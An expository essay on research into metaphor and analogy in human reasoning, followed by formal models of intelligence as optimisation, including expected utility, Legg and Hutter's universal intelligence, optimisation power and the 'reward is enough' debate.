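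The new ratings are a good reason for the change, but Thibodeau and Boroditsky made it knowing that the old classification had produced no effect. The remaining difference is also small. With 423 and 453 people in the two groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The effect reached statistical significance in a model that included age, sex and politics. Their next experiment is more convincing because it left out the disputed policy and offered only street patrols or educational reform. In the beast group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group, a difference that just reached significance.

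Thibodeau and Boroditsky also rejected "problem" as a neutral comparison, because people rated it a much less severe description of crime than "beast" or "virus". They are right that no wording is perfectly neutral, but without a baseline, an experiment can show only that the two metaphors have different effects, not which of them changes people's minds. People rated "beast" and "virus" almost equally severe, so the beast version probably didn't increase support for enforcement just by making crime sound worse.

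Christmann and Göhring's *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (2016) is similarly inconclusive. They asked 115 people for their own solutions, and the beast group proposed more enforcement. But this was significant only in a test for a difference in the predicted direction, and only when they left out the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. The original study had included such answers.

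In the largest experiment by Steen and colleagues and the two that Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran in reply, the effect was between zero and eight percentage points, compared with 17 or 18 in the original study. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported in 2011 that the metaphors made more difference than whether someone was a Republican or a Democrat, but in their 2015 paper politics made the larger difference, at 10 to 20 points compared with 5 to 7 for the metaphor.

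### The career of metaphor

*The Career of Metaphor*, a 2005 paper by Brian Bowdle and Dedre Gentner, proposes that people process a metaphor differently once it becomes familiar. Someone who hears for the first time that a gene is a blueprint has to compare the two. The listener matches the gene to the architect's drawing and the organism to the building, and sees that the gene guides the organism's construction as the drawing guides the building's. After enough such comparisons, "blueprint" acquires a second meaning, roughly "anything that provides a plan". The listener can then understand the sentence by placing genes in that category, without thinking about architects.

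On this account, new metaphors work by comparison and familiar ones can work by categorisation. Bowdle and Gentner found some support for this in the wording people prefer. People favoured "is like" for new figures of speech, which suits comparison, and were readier to accept a plain "is" for familiar ones, which suits categorisation. Christmann and Göhring tried both wordings because describing crime as a beast is unusual in German. They found no overall difference between "crime is a beast" and "crime is like a beast", but with fewer than 30 people in each group, they could easily have missed one.

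The career account creates a difficulty for Lakoff and Johnson. Their main evidence is expressions so common that speakers hardly notice them, and people are most likely to understand such expressions from a stored meaning. A speaker who says that the holidays are approaching may be using an ordinary sense of "approach" without thinking about movement. In that case, the expression is evidence that somebody once compared the passing of time to movement, and perhaps that children still learn the word through that comparison. Hofstadter, who treats metaphor and analogy as the same thing, would say that applying the stored meaning is itself an analogy, but that analogy no longer involves movement.

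The evidence supports Murphy's weak claim but not his strong one. Space can influence judgements about time, even without words. A metaphor for crime may shift some people's policy preferences by a few points. The effect is probably largest when the metaphor comes early and the rest of the text can be read in its terms. None of the experiments shows that people would lack a concept of time or crime without the metaphor. To show that, a researcher would have to find people who had never learned the mapping, or had lost it, and who could not draw the conclusions it is supposed to supply.

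## How much of human thinking runs on analogy, and when does it mislead?

In the metaphor experiments, researchers supplied a comparison and looked for its influence. To judge how much thinking depends on analogy, we also need to know how often people come up with a useful comparison on their own, and how often they miss one they have in memory. Psychologists have studied this since about 1980, often using a puzzle about a tumour.

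### The radiation problem

The psychologist Karl Duncker devised a puzzle in which a doctor must destroy an inoperable stomach tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the tissue in its path, and a weak ray would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) tested whether a story on a quite different subject would help. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to it, but all of them are mined, and a large force would set off the mines but a small group would not. He therefore divides his army into small groups and sends them down different roads to arrive at the same time. The fortress corresponds to the tumour and the army to the rays.

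| What people had to work with | Number of people | Found the solution, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| The story in front of them, and a hint that it might help | 47 | 76% |
| The story memorised along with two irrelevant ones, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| The same three stories memorised, with a hint | 12 | 92% |
| The story memorised on its own, no hint | 17 | 41% |
| The same 17 people after a hint | 17 | 76% |

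Among the people who memorised three stories, those given a hint were told only that one of the stories might help, not which one or how. Those without the hint remembered the general's story just as well, so the ones who failed had what they needed in memory but didn't think of using it. Even the 20% figure may be too high, because it represents three people, two of whom gave incomplete solutions and reported that the stories hadn't occurred to them.

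These groups were small, but Pedone et al. (2001) describe a similar pattern across Gick and Holyoak's experiments. About 10% of people solved the problem with no story and about 30% with one, and a further 50% or so solved it after a hint. So most people can map the story onto the problem once they know they should, and their main difficulty is noticing that it is relevant.

Gick and Holyoak also tested a version in which the general has to put on a parade that the whole country can see, and again sends small groups down all the roads. With a hint, 49% of the people who read about the parade solved the radiation problem, compared with 76% of those who read about the attack. The general does the same thing in both stories, so people were not merely copying his action. They did better when his problem also matched the doctor's, as structure-mapping theory predicts.

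People who read the helpful story about the attack also suggested fewer other solutions, 1.17 on average compared with 2.12 for people who had no story. Only 2% of those who read it thought of shielding the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 28% of those without a story. Perhaps people stop looking once they have a good answer. If the analogy had been a bad one, though, they would have had fewer alternatives to try.

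### What people remember and what they judge sound

In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) investigated why people fail to recall a parallel case that they have in memory. Students read 32 short stories. About a week later, they read some new ones and wrote down any earlier story that a new one brought to mind. In one of the original stories, a hunter shoots at a hawk called Karla with featherless arrows and misses. Karla gives him some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again.

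Each student read one of four new versions. A separate group rated each match from 1 to 5 for soundness, meaning how well someone could predict one story from the other.

| New story | Shared with the original | Recalled the original | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sportsman shoots at an eagle and misses; she gives him feathers and he promises to leave eagles alone | Characters, events and plot | 56% | 4.41 |
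| A country's missiles miss its neighbour; the neighbour sells it computers and it promises peace | Events and plot | 12% | 4.16 |
| An eagle gives a sportsman feathers in return for a promise; he then shoots her with a bolt that carries them | Characters and events | 53% | 2.70 |
| A country sells its neighbour computers in return for a promise; the neighbour then attacks with missiles that use them | Events only | 9% | 2.58 |

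The percentages and ratings are averages over 20 sets of stories like these. Similar characters strongly affected what students remembered but barely affected what people judged sound, and the pattern was reversed for a shared plot. In another experiment, people recalled 17% of the originals when given stories that had only similar characters or objects in common with them, and 7% when given stories with the same plot and events but different characters.

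People rated the computer story, which had the matching plot, as more similar to Karla's than the story of the betrayed eagle, but the eagle story reminded them of Karla's far more often. Recall therefore didn't simply follow people's judgments of overall similarity. The students had still taken in the plots. When Gentner and colleagues gave a recognition test, people could use the relational structure to tell possible matches apart.

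To explain these results, Gentner and colleagues proposed a program called MAC/FAC, for "many are called but few are chosen". It first makes a quick, crude comparison between the present situation and everything in memory, then compares the structure of the few best candidates more carefully. The program may therefore discard an analogy with unfamiliar characters before examining its structure.

Searching by surface likeness often works, because things that look alike often behave alike. Someone who enjoyed one mango can reasonably expect to enjoy another. But such searches can also mislead. Gentner and colleagues describe a study in which Brian Ross taught people several principles of probability, each with its own story, such as one about a drunk and his keys. People later did worse on a problem when its story resembled one they had learned with the wrong principle than when its story was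 unfamiliar.

These experiments come close to testing Hofstadter's central cognitive loop, since they count the parallels that people miss. The results do not favour his view that shared essences drive remindings. In the experiment with four versions, a shared plot raised recall by only three percentage points, which was not a reliable difference. An earlier experiment gave his view more support, since a shared plot raised recall from 25% to 44%, although similar characters raised it to 78%. Hofstadter could also say that people care more about their own lives than about stories they read once for an experiment. And someone with many thousands of memories could have frequent remindings even if each parallel had only a small chance of coming to mind.

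### Analogies in working laboratories

For *How scientists think*, Dunbar spent a year with four leading molecular biology laboratories and recorded their weekly meetings, because he found that scientists often couldn't remember afterwards how their ideas had developed. In 16 meetings he counted 99 analogies, or about six per meeting. He counted a comparison only if the speaker used it to explain or change an idea, not just to remark that two things were alike. One scientist, for example, compared the Ebola and herpes viruses to explain why Ebola was better for studying a particular question.

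Kretz and Krawczyk (2014), in *Expert analogy use in a naturalistic setting*, counted the analogies made by a group of economists and students who met to discuss research papers. They found 97 in 427 minutes, or about one every four and a half minutes. In 78% of those on which the two coders agreed, the things compared had no obvious surface similarity. Dunbar and Blanchette, in *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition*, likewise report that scientists often relied on structural similarities, unlike the participants in many experiments that test what people are reminded of.

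The findings are compatible because the two kinds of study measure different things. An experimenter who has planted a story in someone's memory can count the failures to use it, whereas an observer at a meeting can count only the analogies people make, not the ones they miss. A biologist might overlook nine out of ten useful parallels and still mention several in an hour.

Speakers at a meeting can also draw on anything they know, while participants in the radiation experiments had to find one particular story from a remote subject. Scientists seldom draw analogies from such distant subjects. Kretz and Krawczyk report that 98% of the analogies in Dunbar's studies came from biology, though more than half linked things with no apparent surface likeness. Two viruses, for example, may look quite different and still belong to the same field. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that even beginners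 in subjects such as statistics and programming often use one worked example to solve another problem in the same subject, but seldom transfer a solution between dissimilar subjects without prompting, which is the ability the radiation problem tests.

But biology may be unusual. About half of the economists' analogies came from outside economics, and speakers chose these mainly to give listeners a mental picture. The comparison someone chooses to explain a point may not be the one that led them to it. The 78% figure also covers only the analogies the economists made, not all the comparisons that came to mind, because Kretz and Krawczyk excluded comparisons that rested only on literal similarity.

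Experts may also be better at rejecting bad matches. Gentner and colleagues cite a study by Laura Novick in which expert mathematicians, like novices, often first recalled problems that were similar only on the surface, but discarded them sooner than novices did. A recording of a meeting would include only the analogy that the speaker kept after silently dismissing others.

Experience with several examples probably helps too. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, proposed that people who compare stories can extract a general schema, such as "divide a force and bring the parts together at the target", and recognise it in new problems. Gentner adds that people are more likely to retain a shared structure if they have a name for it. But the benefit is fragile. Needham and Begg (1991) report that two stories produced unprompted transfer in Gick and Holyoak's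 experiment, but not in a later one where a new experimenter presented the tumour problem in a different typeface. In Catrambone and Holyoak's work, three stories helped more than one only if people made specific comparisons between them.

Scientists may have another advantage: they usually have an unsolved problem in mind when they come across something useful. Christensen and Schunn (2005) gave people problems first and helpful analogies later, and found that people used the analogies without a hint. But when Gick and Holyoak put the tumour problem before the story, only 35% of people solved it without a hint, compared with 41% of those who read the story first. The order may matter only for some problems.

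### Children and other animals

Keith Holyoak, Gick's collaborator on the radiation experiments, thinks only humans can reason by analogy about any subject. In The MIT Press Reader's *Analogy and the Roots of Creative Intelligence*, an interview about his recent book, he says this ability begins at about age three and is well established by five or six. He attributes it to a "Late System" for general reasoning, which continues to develop until adulthood. Infants and many other animals have only "Early Systems", each of which handles a limited domain, such as cause and effect.

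Holyoak and his students gave children a version of the radiation experiment. In their story, a genie moves his jewels from one bottle to another some way off by rolling up his magic carpet, stretching it between the bottles and letting the jewels roll through. The children then had to move some balls to a bowl beyond their reach, using objects including scissors, string, tape and a large sheet of paper. Without a hint, one four-year-old thought of rolling the paper into a tube. Children aged 10 to 12 nearly always found the solution, at least after a hint.

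The age of three is only an approximate starting point, because children don't master all relations at once. They understand "same" before "different", a well-established finding that Ichien et al. (2023) discuss. One explanation is that children have to understand "different" as "not same", and negation makes reasoning harder.

Experimenters have tested animals on much simpler problems. An animal might see a pair of identical shapes and have to choose another identical pair, made of new shapes, over a pair whose shapes differ. Because the shapes are new, the animal has to match the relation between them. AnimalWise's *Analogical Reasoning in Animals* (2011) describes an attempt to teach five capuchin monkeys this kind of task. One, Roberta, succeeded after 21,888 trials. She began with displays of four items and then mastered displays of two, which researchers had thought only apes could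 do.

Roberta's success suggests that monkeys can match some relations. It doesn't refute Holyoak, because his claim is about relations in any domain and she needed thousands of trials to learn about them in one. She may also have used something simpler than a relation. Four identical shapes look more uniform than four different ones, so a monkey could choose the display that looks equally uniform. That would be harder with only two shapes, so her later success with two is more impressive. Failures are ambiguous too, since the monkey may not have understood what the experimenter wanted.

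### Is all thought analogy?

If "analogy" means matching by shared relations, the evidence is against Hofstadter's claim that nearly all thought is analogy. Infants recognise faces and learn about causes before they can reason about relations in general. Adults can reason that way, but what comes to mind still depends heavily on surface similarity.

If Holyoak is right, infants and animals can recognise things without having a general ability to match relations. None of these studies found that ability without recognition, so Hofstadter can still argue that one mechanism handles easy matches early in life and harder ones later.

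Hofstadter can also fall back on his broader sense of analogy, which includes being reminded of a hawk by an eagle. The laboratory failures then no longer count against him, since people who miss the general's story are presumably being reminded of something else. One participant in Gick and Holyoak's first experiment attributed his solution to an advertisement he had read for a company that repairs expensive light bulbs by aiming lasers from several angles, so that they fuse the broken filament without damaging the glass. Some of the 8% who solved the problem with no story may have had similar private analogies, so the experiments can't set an upper limit on how often people use them. But Hofstadter's pier story was interesting because it linked situations with almost no surface likeness, and the broader claim doesn't require such a link. People do make these links, though the experiments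 suggest that they miss many more.

### When an analogy supports its conclusion

An analogy that comes to mind easily may still be a poor reason to believe something. In her 1966 book *Models and Analogies in Science*, the philosopher Mary Hesse suggested testing an analogy by writing it as a table, with the base in one column and the target in another. For each row, one asks whether the two situations are alike, are known to differ, or could turn out either way. Within each column, one asks how the features depend on each other, especially what causes what.

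The general and the doctor can illustrate both a good analogy and a bad one. Suppose the general needs 100 soldiers at the fortress, and a road is safe for only 20 at a time. Suppose destroying the tumour takes a dose of 100 units, and healthy tissue can bear only 20.

| | Army | Rays | Alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed at the target | 100 soldiers | 100 units | Yes |
| Safe limit on one route | 20 soldiers | 20 units | Yes |
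| What travels | People | Radiation | No |
| Five parts by five routes at once | Add up to 100 only at the fortress | Add up to 100 only at the tumour | Yes |
| Five parts in turn by one route | Wait near the fortress until there are 100 | Can't wait for one another | No |

The good analogy uses five routes. The general succeeds because each road carries only 20 soldiers, but the groups combine at the fortress. The rays add up in the same way. Soldiers are people and rays are not, but this difference is harmless because the addition doesn't depend on it.

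In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, people had to solve the general's problem for themselves, and 24 of the 45 suggested sending small groups one after another down the same road. Of these, 42% went on to suggest spreading the radiation over time, compared with 14% of the others. The analogy misleads because the plan could work for the general, whose soldiers can gather near the fortress before they attack, but doesn't work for the doctor in the puzzle. If the effect of each ray fades before the next arrives, the tumour never receives more than 20 units at a time. If the effects build up, they reach 100 in the healthy tissue along their shared path as well as in the tumour. For Hesse, a known difference like this defeats the analogy, because it removes something the cause depends on.

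Paul Bartha, another philosopher, makes the downward reading more demanding in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). He requires a prior association, an explicit statement of how the feature to be carried across is connected, in the base, to the features the two situations share. There must also be no good reason to think that this connection would fail in the target. For the five routes, the association could be "parts that travel separately and arrive together are strong only where they meet", which isn't specific to soldiers. For the single route, it would have to include "those who arrive first wait for the rest", and anyone who writes that down can see that rays don't wait. Bartha allows connections that aren't causal, such as a mathematical proof or a statistical correlation, so his test also covers analogies between numbers or shapes.

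An analogy can pass both tests and still lead to a false conclusion. Sound and light both reflect from surfaces and spread around obstacles, and sound does so because it is a wave moving through a medium such as air. Nineteenth-century physicists concluded that light must also have a medium, which they called the ether. They had a clear prior association and knew of no difference that would undermine it, so the analogy gave them a good reason to look for the ether. Their experiments failed to detect it, and physicists eventually abandoned the idea.

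### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, is more suspicious of analogies. In two essays from 2008, *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* and *Failure By Analogy*, he attacks the argument that because two things are alike in some respects, a property of one must also belong to the other. For example, someone might argue that a circuit board can add because its beads of solder look a little like the beads of an abacus, which can add. But the board would add just as well if its solder looked nothing like beads, or if every abacus disappeared, so Yudkowsky advises reasoning about how the board itself works.

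Structure-mapping theory already addresses part of this objection. The likeness between beads and solder is a shared attribute, so Gentner's rules would discard it. People seem to judge analogies the same way, since they gave low soundness ratings to stories that shared characters but not a plot. But surface matches come to mind most easily, so people have many chances to make the mistake that worries Yudkowsky.

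The rest of the objection still stands. Systematicity selects relations that are connected in the base, but it doesn't establish that the same connections exist in the target. The structure-mapping engine would have inferred that a difference in temperature makes heat flow even if heat had worked in some other way. Hesse and Bartha say more about when to believe an analogy's conclusion, but even they accept an analogy until somebody finds a difference that matters.

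People can have good evidence that two things share a cause without knowing what the cause is, so they can sometimes trust an analogy without knowing how the target works. If a new drug damages the livers of rats, a toxicologist has reason to worry about human livers, even if nobody knows how the drug does its damage. Rats and humans inherited their livers from a common ancestor, so many of the same processes probably occur in both. This analogy is consistent with Yudkowsky's objection, because it depends on more than how the livers look. If the objection also required people to know how the target works, it would make analogies pointless, because they could then predict the target's behaviour without one.

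Analogies can also suggest ideas that other evidence then has to support. Yudkowsky points out that the Wright brothers didn't refer to birds when they calculated that their aeroplane would fly. His critics reply that the brothers' method of controlling it, by twisting the wings, came from watching birds. Both can be right, since the brothers got an idea from birds and then used tests and calculations to confirm that it worked.

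Yudkowsky's main target was the belief that artificial neural networks would become intelligent because they resemble the brain. Large neural networks have since become very capable, and some readers regard the essays as a failed prediction. Others say that he was criticising a bad reason for optimism and never claimed that the networks would fail. He was sceptical in the essays about building intelligence without a theory of how it works, and the success of neural networks counts against that scepticism. That success gives much less support to the argument from resemblance, because one of today's large networks trained only to play chess would resemble a brain just as much but couldn't summarise a contract or explain a joke.

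## What does it mean to model intelligence as optimisation?

Theories of analogy describe how people come to see a situation in a useful way. Optimisation models instead measure the intelligence of an agent (a person, animal or machine that acts) by how well its actions serve its objectives. The computer scientist Stuart Russell defines intelligence this way in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*: an agent is intelligent to the extent that it chooses actions it can expect to achieve its objectives.

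Under the definition, whether a choice is intelligent depends on what the agent could expect, not on what happens afterwards. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with a game. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and points to each in turn. The player wins the note by saying yes or loses it by saying no. After a dozen notes, any sensible player says yes every time. But the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive, but only by luck.

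### Expected utility

To make Russell's definition exact, we need a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an action a is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely the action makes each outcome s:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s).

Suppose a driver can take one of two roads to a railway station. The short road takes 8 minutes if a level crossing is open, which it is 80% of the time, and 30 minutes if it is closed. The long road always takes 14 minutes. If she wants to minimise her average journey time, the short road is better, because it takes 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 30 = 12.4 minutes on average. If she only cares about catching a train that leaves in 20 minutes, we can give catching it a utility of 1 and missing it a utility of 0. The long road is then better, with an expected utility of 1 compared with 0.8.

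In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that this way of choosing follows from four conditions on an agent's preferences between gambles:

- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that it likes exactly as much as B.
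- **Independence.** If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the other 50% brings the same thing in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage above zero.

An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. We can work out the utilities from its choices. Suppose we give its best outcome a utility of 1 and its worst a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, then B has a utility of 0.7.

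For this result to apply, the agent needn't calculate anything, only choose as if it were optimising. However, people don't always meet the conditions. In experiments that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, most people preferred a guaranteed 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires U(3,000) to be greater than 0.8 × U(4,000). The second requires 0.25 × U(3,000) to be less than 0.2 × U(4,000). Multiplying both sides by 4 makes U(3,000) less than 0.8 × U(4,000), which contradicts the first requirement, so no utility function fits both choices. Expected utility therefore describes people's choices only approximately, though many economists and philosophers still defend it as a standard for how people ought to choose.

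### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Expected utility identifies the best action in a given situation, but doesn't say how intelligent an agent is overall. For that, Legg and Hutter began with other people's definitions. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), they found three common features. Intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, it concerns success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and in *Universal Intelligence* they turned the phrase into a formula:

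Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, as a rule that gives the probability of each next action after any history of events |
| μ | An environment, as a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward after any history |
| E | The set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1 |
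| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in the environment |
| K(μ) | The environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

A reward is a number indicating how good the agent's present situation is. The environment gives the rewards, so it also sets the goal. An environment for chess, for example, would reward winning. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and receives a reward if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, two heads come up in 81% of tosses, so an agent that keeps count and switches its guess to two will receive more reward than one that keeps guessing one. The measure therefore favours learning, without specifying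 how the agent should learn.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. Since there are infinitely many environments, they can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, people who are asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. Although 58 is consistent with the sequence, it would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

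The following toy case has only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits.

| Environment | Weight | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Second | 1/4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Third | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Weighted total | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Agent B's total is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5. The two agents therefore count as equally intelligent, although A scores perfectly in one environment and earns nothing in the others, while B earns something in all of them. Someone who knew only the totals couldn't tell which agent to trust with a new task.

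Including all environments gives specialists much lower scores. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess, which has a tiny weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that notes which action has brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats it. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's, has the highest score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score, though Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score from a sample of environments.

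A drawback of the preference for simplicity is that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that (*Intelligence via ultrafilters*, 2019).

A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024. If a different language swapped the weights of the first and third environments in the toy case, agent A would score 0.125 and agent B 0.65. Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of language could change the ranking, but expected it to make little difference for highly intelligent machines as long as the language was simple.

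Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of language can matter without that restriction. For any behaviour that a program could carry out, such as always pressing the left button, one can design a language that gives a very high weight to an environment where any other action brings zero reward for ever. A version of AIXI that uses this language will keep pressing left because it expects to lose all future reward if it stops, so it never discovers that other actions are safe. When measured using a different language, it may score close to the minimum. Conversely, any behaviour a program could carry out will score close to the maximum under some language. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". Such languages look contrived, but there is no agreed way to exclude them.

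Bennett (2025) argues in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* that a program's success depends on the hardware that runs it and on the surroundings that determine what counts as success. Bennett therefore thinks it is pointless to attribute a degree of intelligence to software alone.

### Optimisation power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure that applies to what an agent achieves in one case. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks the possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, and counts how many are at least as good as the one it reached. If there are N possible outcomes and n of them are at least that good, then

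optimisation power = log₂(N / n) bits.

Suppose an agent wants all ten light switches in a room to be on. The switches have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings, so an agent that turns them all on has reached the best of 1,024 settings and exerted 10 bits of optimisation power. An agent that reaches one of the best 32 settings has exerted 5 bits.

The answer depends on how we count the outcomes. If we record only the number of switches that are on, there are eleven outcomes, from 0 to 10. Turning them all on is then worth log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, though the agent has done the same thing. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) compares several measures using a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent doesn't act. This provides a basis for choosing how to count, but someone still has to supply the distribution. If each switch would have been on anyway with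 a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the chance of finding all ten on is about 35%, and turning them all on is worth only about 1.5 bits.

We also need to know the agent's preferences in advance. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has a chance of about one in a billion, so someone who decided afterwards that a mind had wanted that sequence could credit the mind with 30 bits. Yudkowsky therefore requires, as is usual for as-if descriptions, that the assumed preferences be simple enough to help predict events. A coin that always lands heads doesn't meet this test, because we can predict its tosses just as well without assuming that it wants to land heads.

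Readers of the essay pointed out that the number of bits doesn't reflect how many attempts the agent needed. Someone who repeatedly set the ten switches at random would need 1,024 attempts on average to get them all on, and would score the same 10 bits as someone who pressed each switch once. Another reader observed that wealth and power also help people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", rather than as bits in any single domain. This definition answers both objections in principle, but the formula measures neither efficiency nor breadth.

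### "Reward is enough"

Legg and Hutter use reward to define success. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error), goes further. His reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single stream of rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out when this is true. The goals have to meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and one more, about how preferences extend over time. Whether the hypothesis holds therefore depends on whose goals we are discussing and whether they meet these conditions.

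In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton extended the idea from goals to abilities. They proposed that we can understand intelligence and all its associated abilities as serving to maximise reward. One of their examples is a squirrel whose reward is to avoid hunger. To do well, it needs perception to recognise good nuts, movement to collect them, planning to decide where to bury them, memory to find them again and social skill to mislead squirrels that might steal them. A single simple goal therefore calls for many abilities in a rich enough environment, and Silver and colleagues infer that researchers don't need a separate objective for each. They also conjecture that a powerful enough agent would acquire all these abilities by learning through trial and error to maximise its reward.

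The squirrel example makes it plausible that an agent seeking reward would have a use for these abilities. It is much weaker evidence that the agent would develop them by trial and error in a reasonable time, because a squirrel inherits a brain and body that evolved over many millions of years. In Marr's terms, "Reward is enough" makes a claim at the computational level and adds a prediction about learning, so analogy could be one of the abilities that serve reward.

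*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects to reducing everything an agent wants to one number. Suppose an animal can graze in a meadow that offers 8 units of food and 2 of safety, or in a thicket that offers 4 of food and 7 of safety. If both count equally, the thicket is better by 11 to 10. If the animal is starving and food counts double, the meadow is better by 18 to 15. An agent that had stored only the totals of 10 and 11 couldn't work out that the meadow was now better, but one that had stored separate rewards for food and safety could. Silver and colleagues could reply that the agent can observe food and safety separately, and that its reward can depend on how hungry it is. The paper also argues that maximising a single number would make a highly capable AI system more likely to cause harm, a worry that would remain even if such a system could learn every ability.

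*Reward is not enough* (2022) goes further. It accepts that reward maximisation has been powerful in a limited class of applications, but concludes that it neither explains what we observe about intelligence nor helps us study it. The disagreement is partly about where an agent gets its goals and its description of the problem, which none of these formulas specifies.

### Why these models appeal

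The formulas are precise enough that people can find exactly where they fail. Leike and Hutter could prove their damaging result because Legg and Hutter's definition left no room for interpretation. Nobody could prove anything comparable about the psychologist Lewis Terman's definition of intelligence as "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", because it doesn't define abstract thinking.

Legg and Hutter's formula applies to anything that acts, because it treats an agent as only a rule for choosing actions. The agent could be a person, an octopus or a program. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) contrasts this measure, called universal intelligence, with the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges can't distinguish its conversation from a person's. Universal intelligence can register small improvements rather than only a pass or a fail, and it doesn't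 use human behaviour as the standard.

Optimisation has also helped people build capable systems. Bennett discusses AlphaGo, the program that defeated a world champion at the board game Go. It searched through possible sequences of moves at run time, and used neural networks trained by optimisation to estimate how likely each was to win. Such successes are good evidence that optimisation is an effective way to build capable machines, but weaker evidence about what intelligence is, because engineers also use optimisation to design things that are not intelligent, such as bridges.

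It may be better to judge a definition by its usefulness. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, borrows four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to the ordinary meaning, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. Chen uses them to compare six definitions, including reward maximisation and efficient learning, and favours one based on predicting the future accurately. But Chen finds that prediction alone doesn't explain how an agent benefits, and so adds the ability to gain from one's predictions. Otherwise, a system that foresaw everything but never acted on it could count as supremely intelligent. This addition makes the definition depend partly on success, as Russell's does.

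### Is there a single scale of intelligence?

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected in 2019 that measuring intelligence by success confuses it with skill. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how unfamiliar the tasks are. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally skilled at a new board game, one after 50 practice games and the other after 50 million. By Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent.

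Legg and Hutter's measure captures some of this, since an agent that learns slowly misses rewards in the meantime. But it doesn't lower an agent's score for knowledge that the designers built in. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter say they would count such a machine as intelligent if it succeeded in a wide range of environments, however it worked. For Chollet, the table would contain its makers' skill, and the machine would show no ability to acquire more.

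Legg and Hutter have a good argument against including computing resources in the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. But that argument concerns hardware and doesn't answer Chollet's point about knowledge and experience. Their disagreement is partly about purpose. Someone who needs a job done today will care about skill, while someone who doesn't know what the next job will be has more reason to care about how quickly a system learns.

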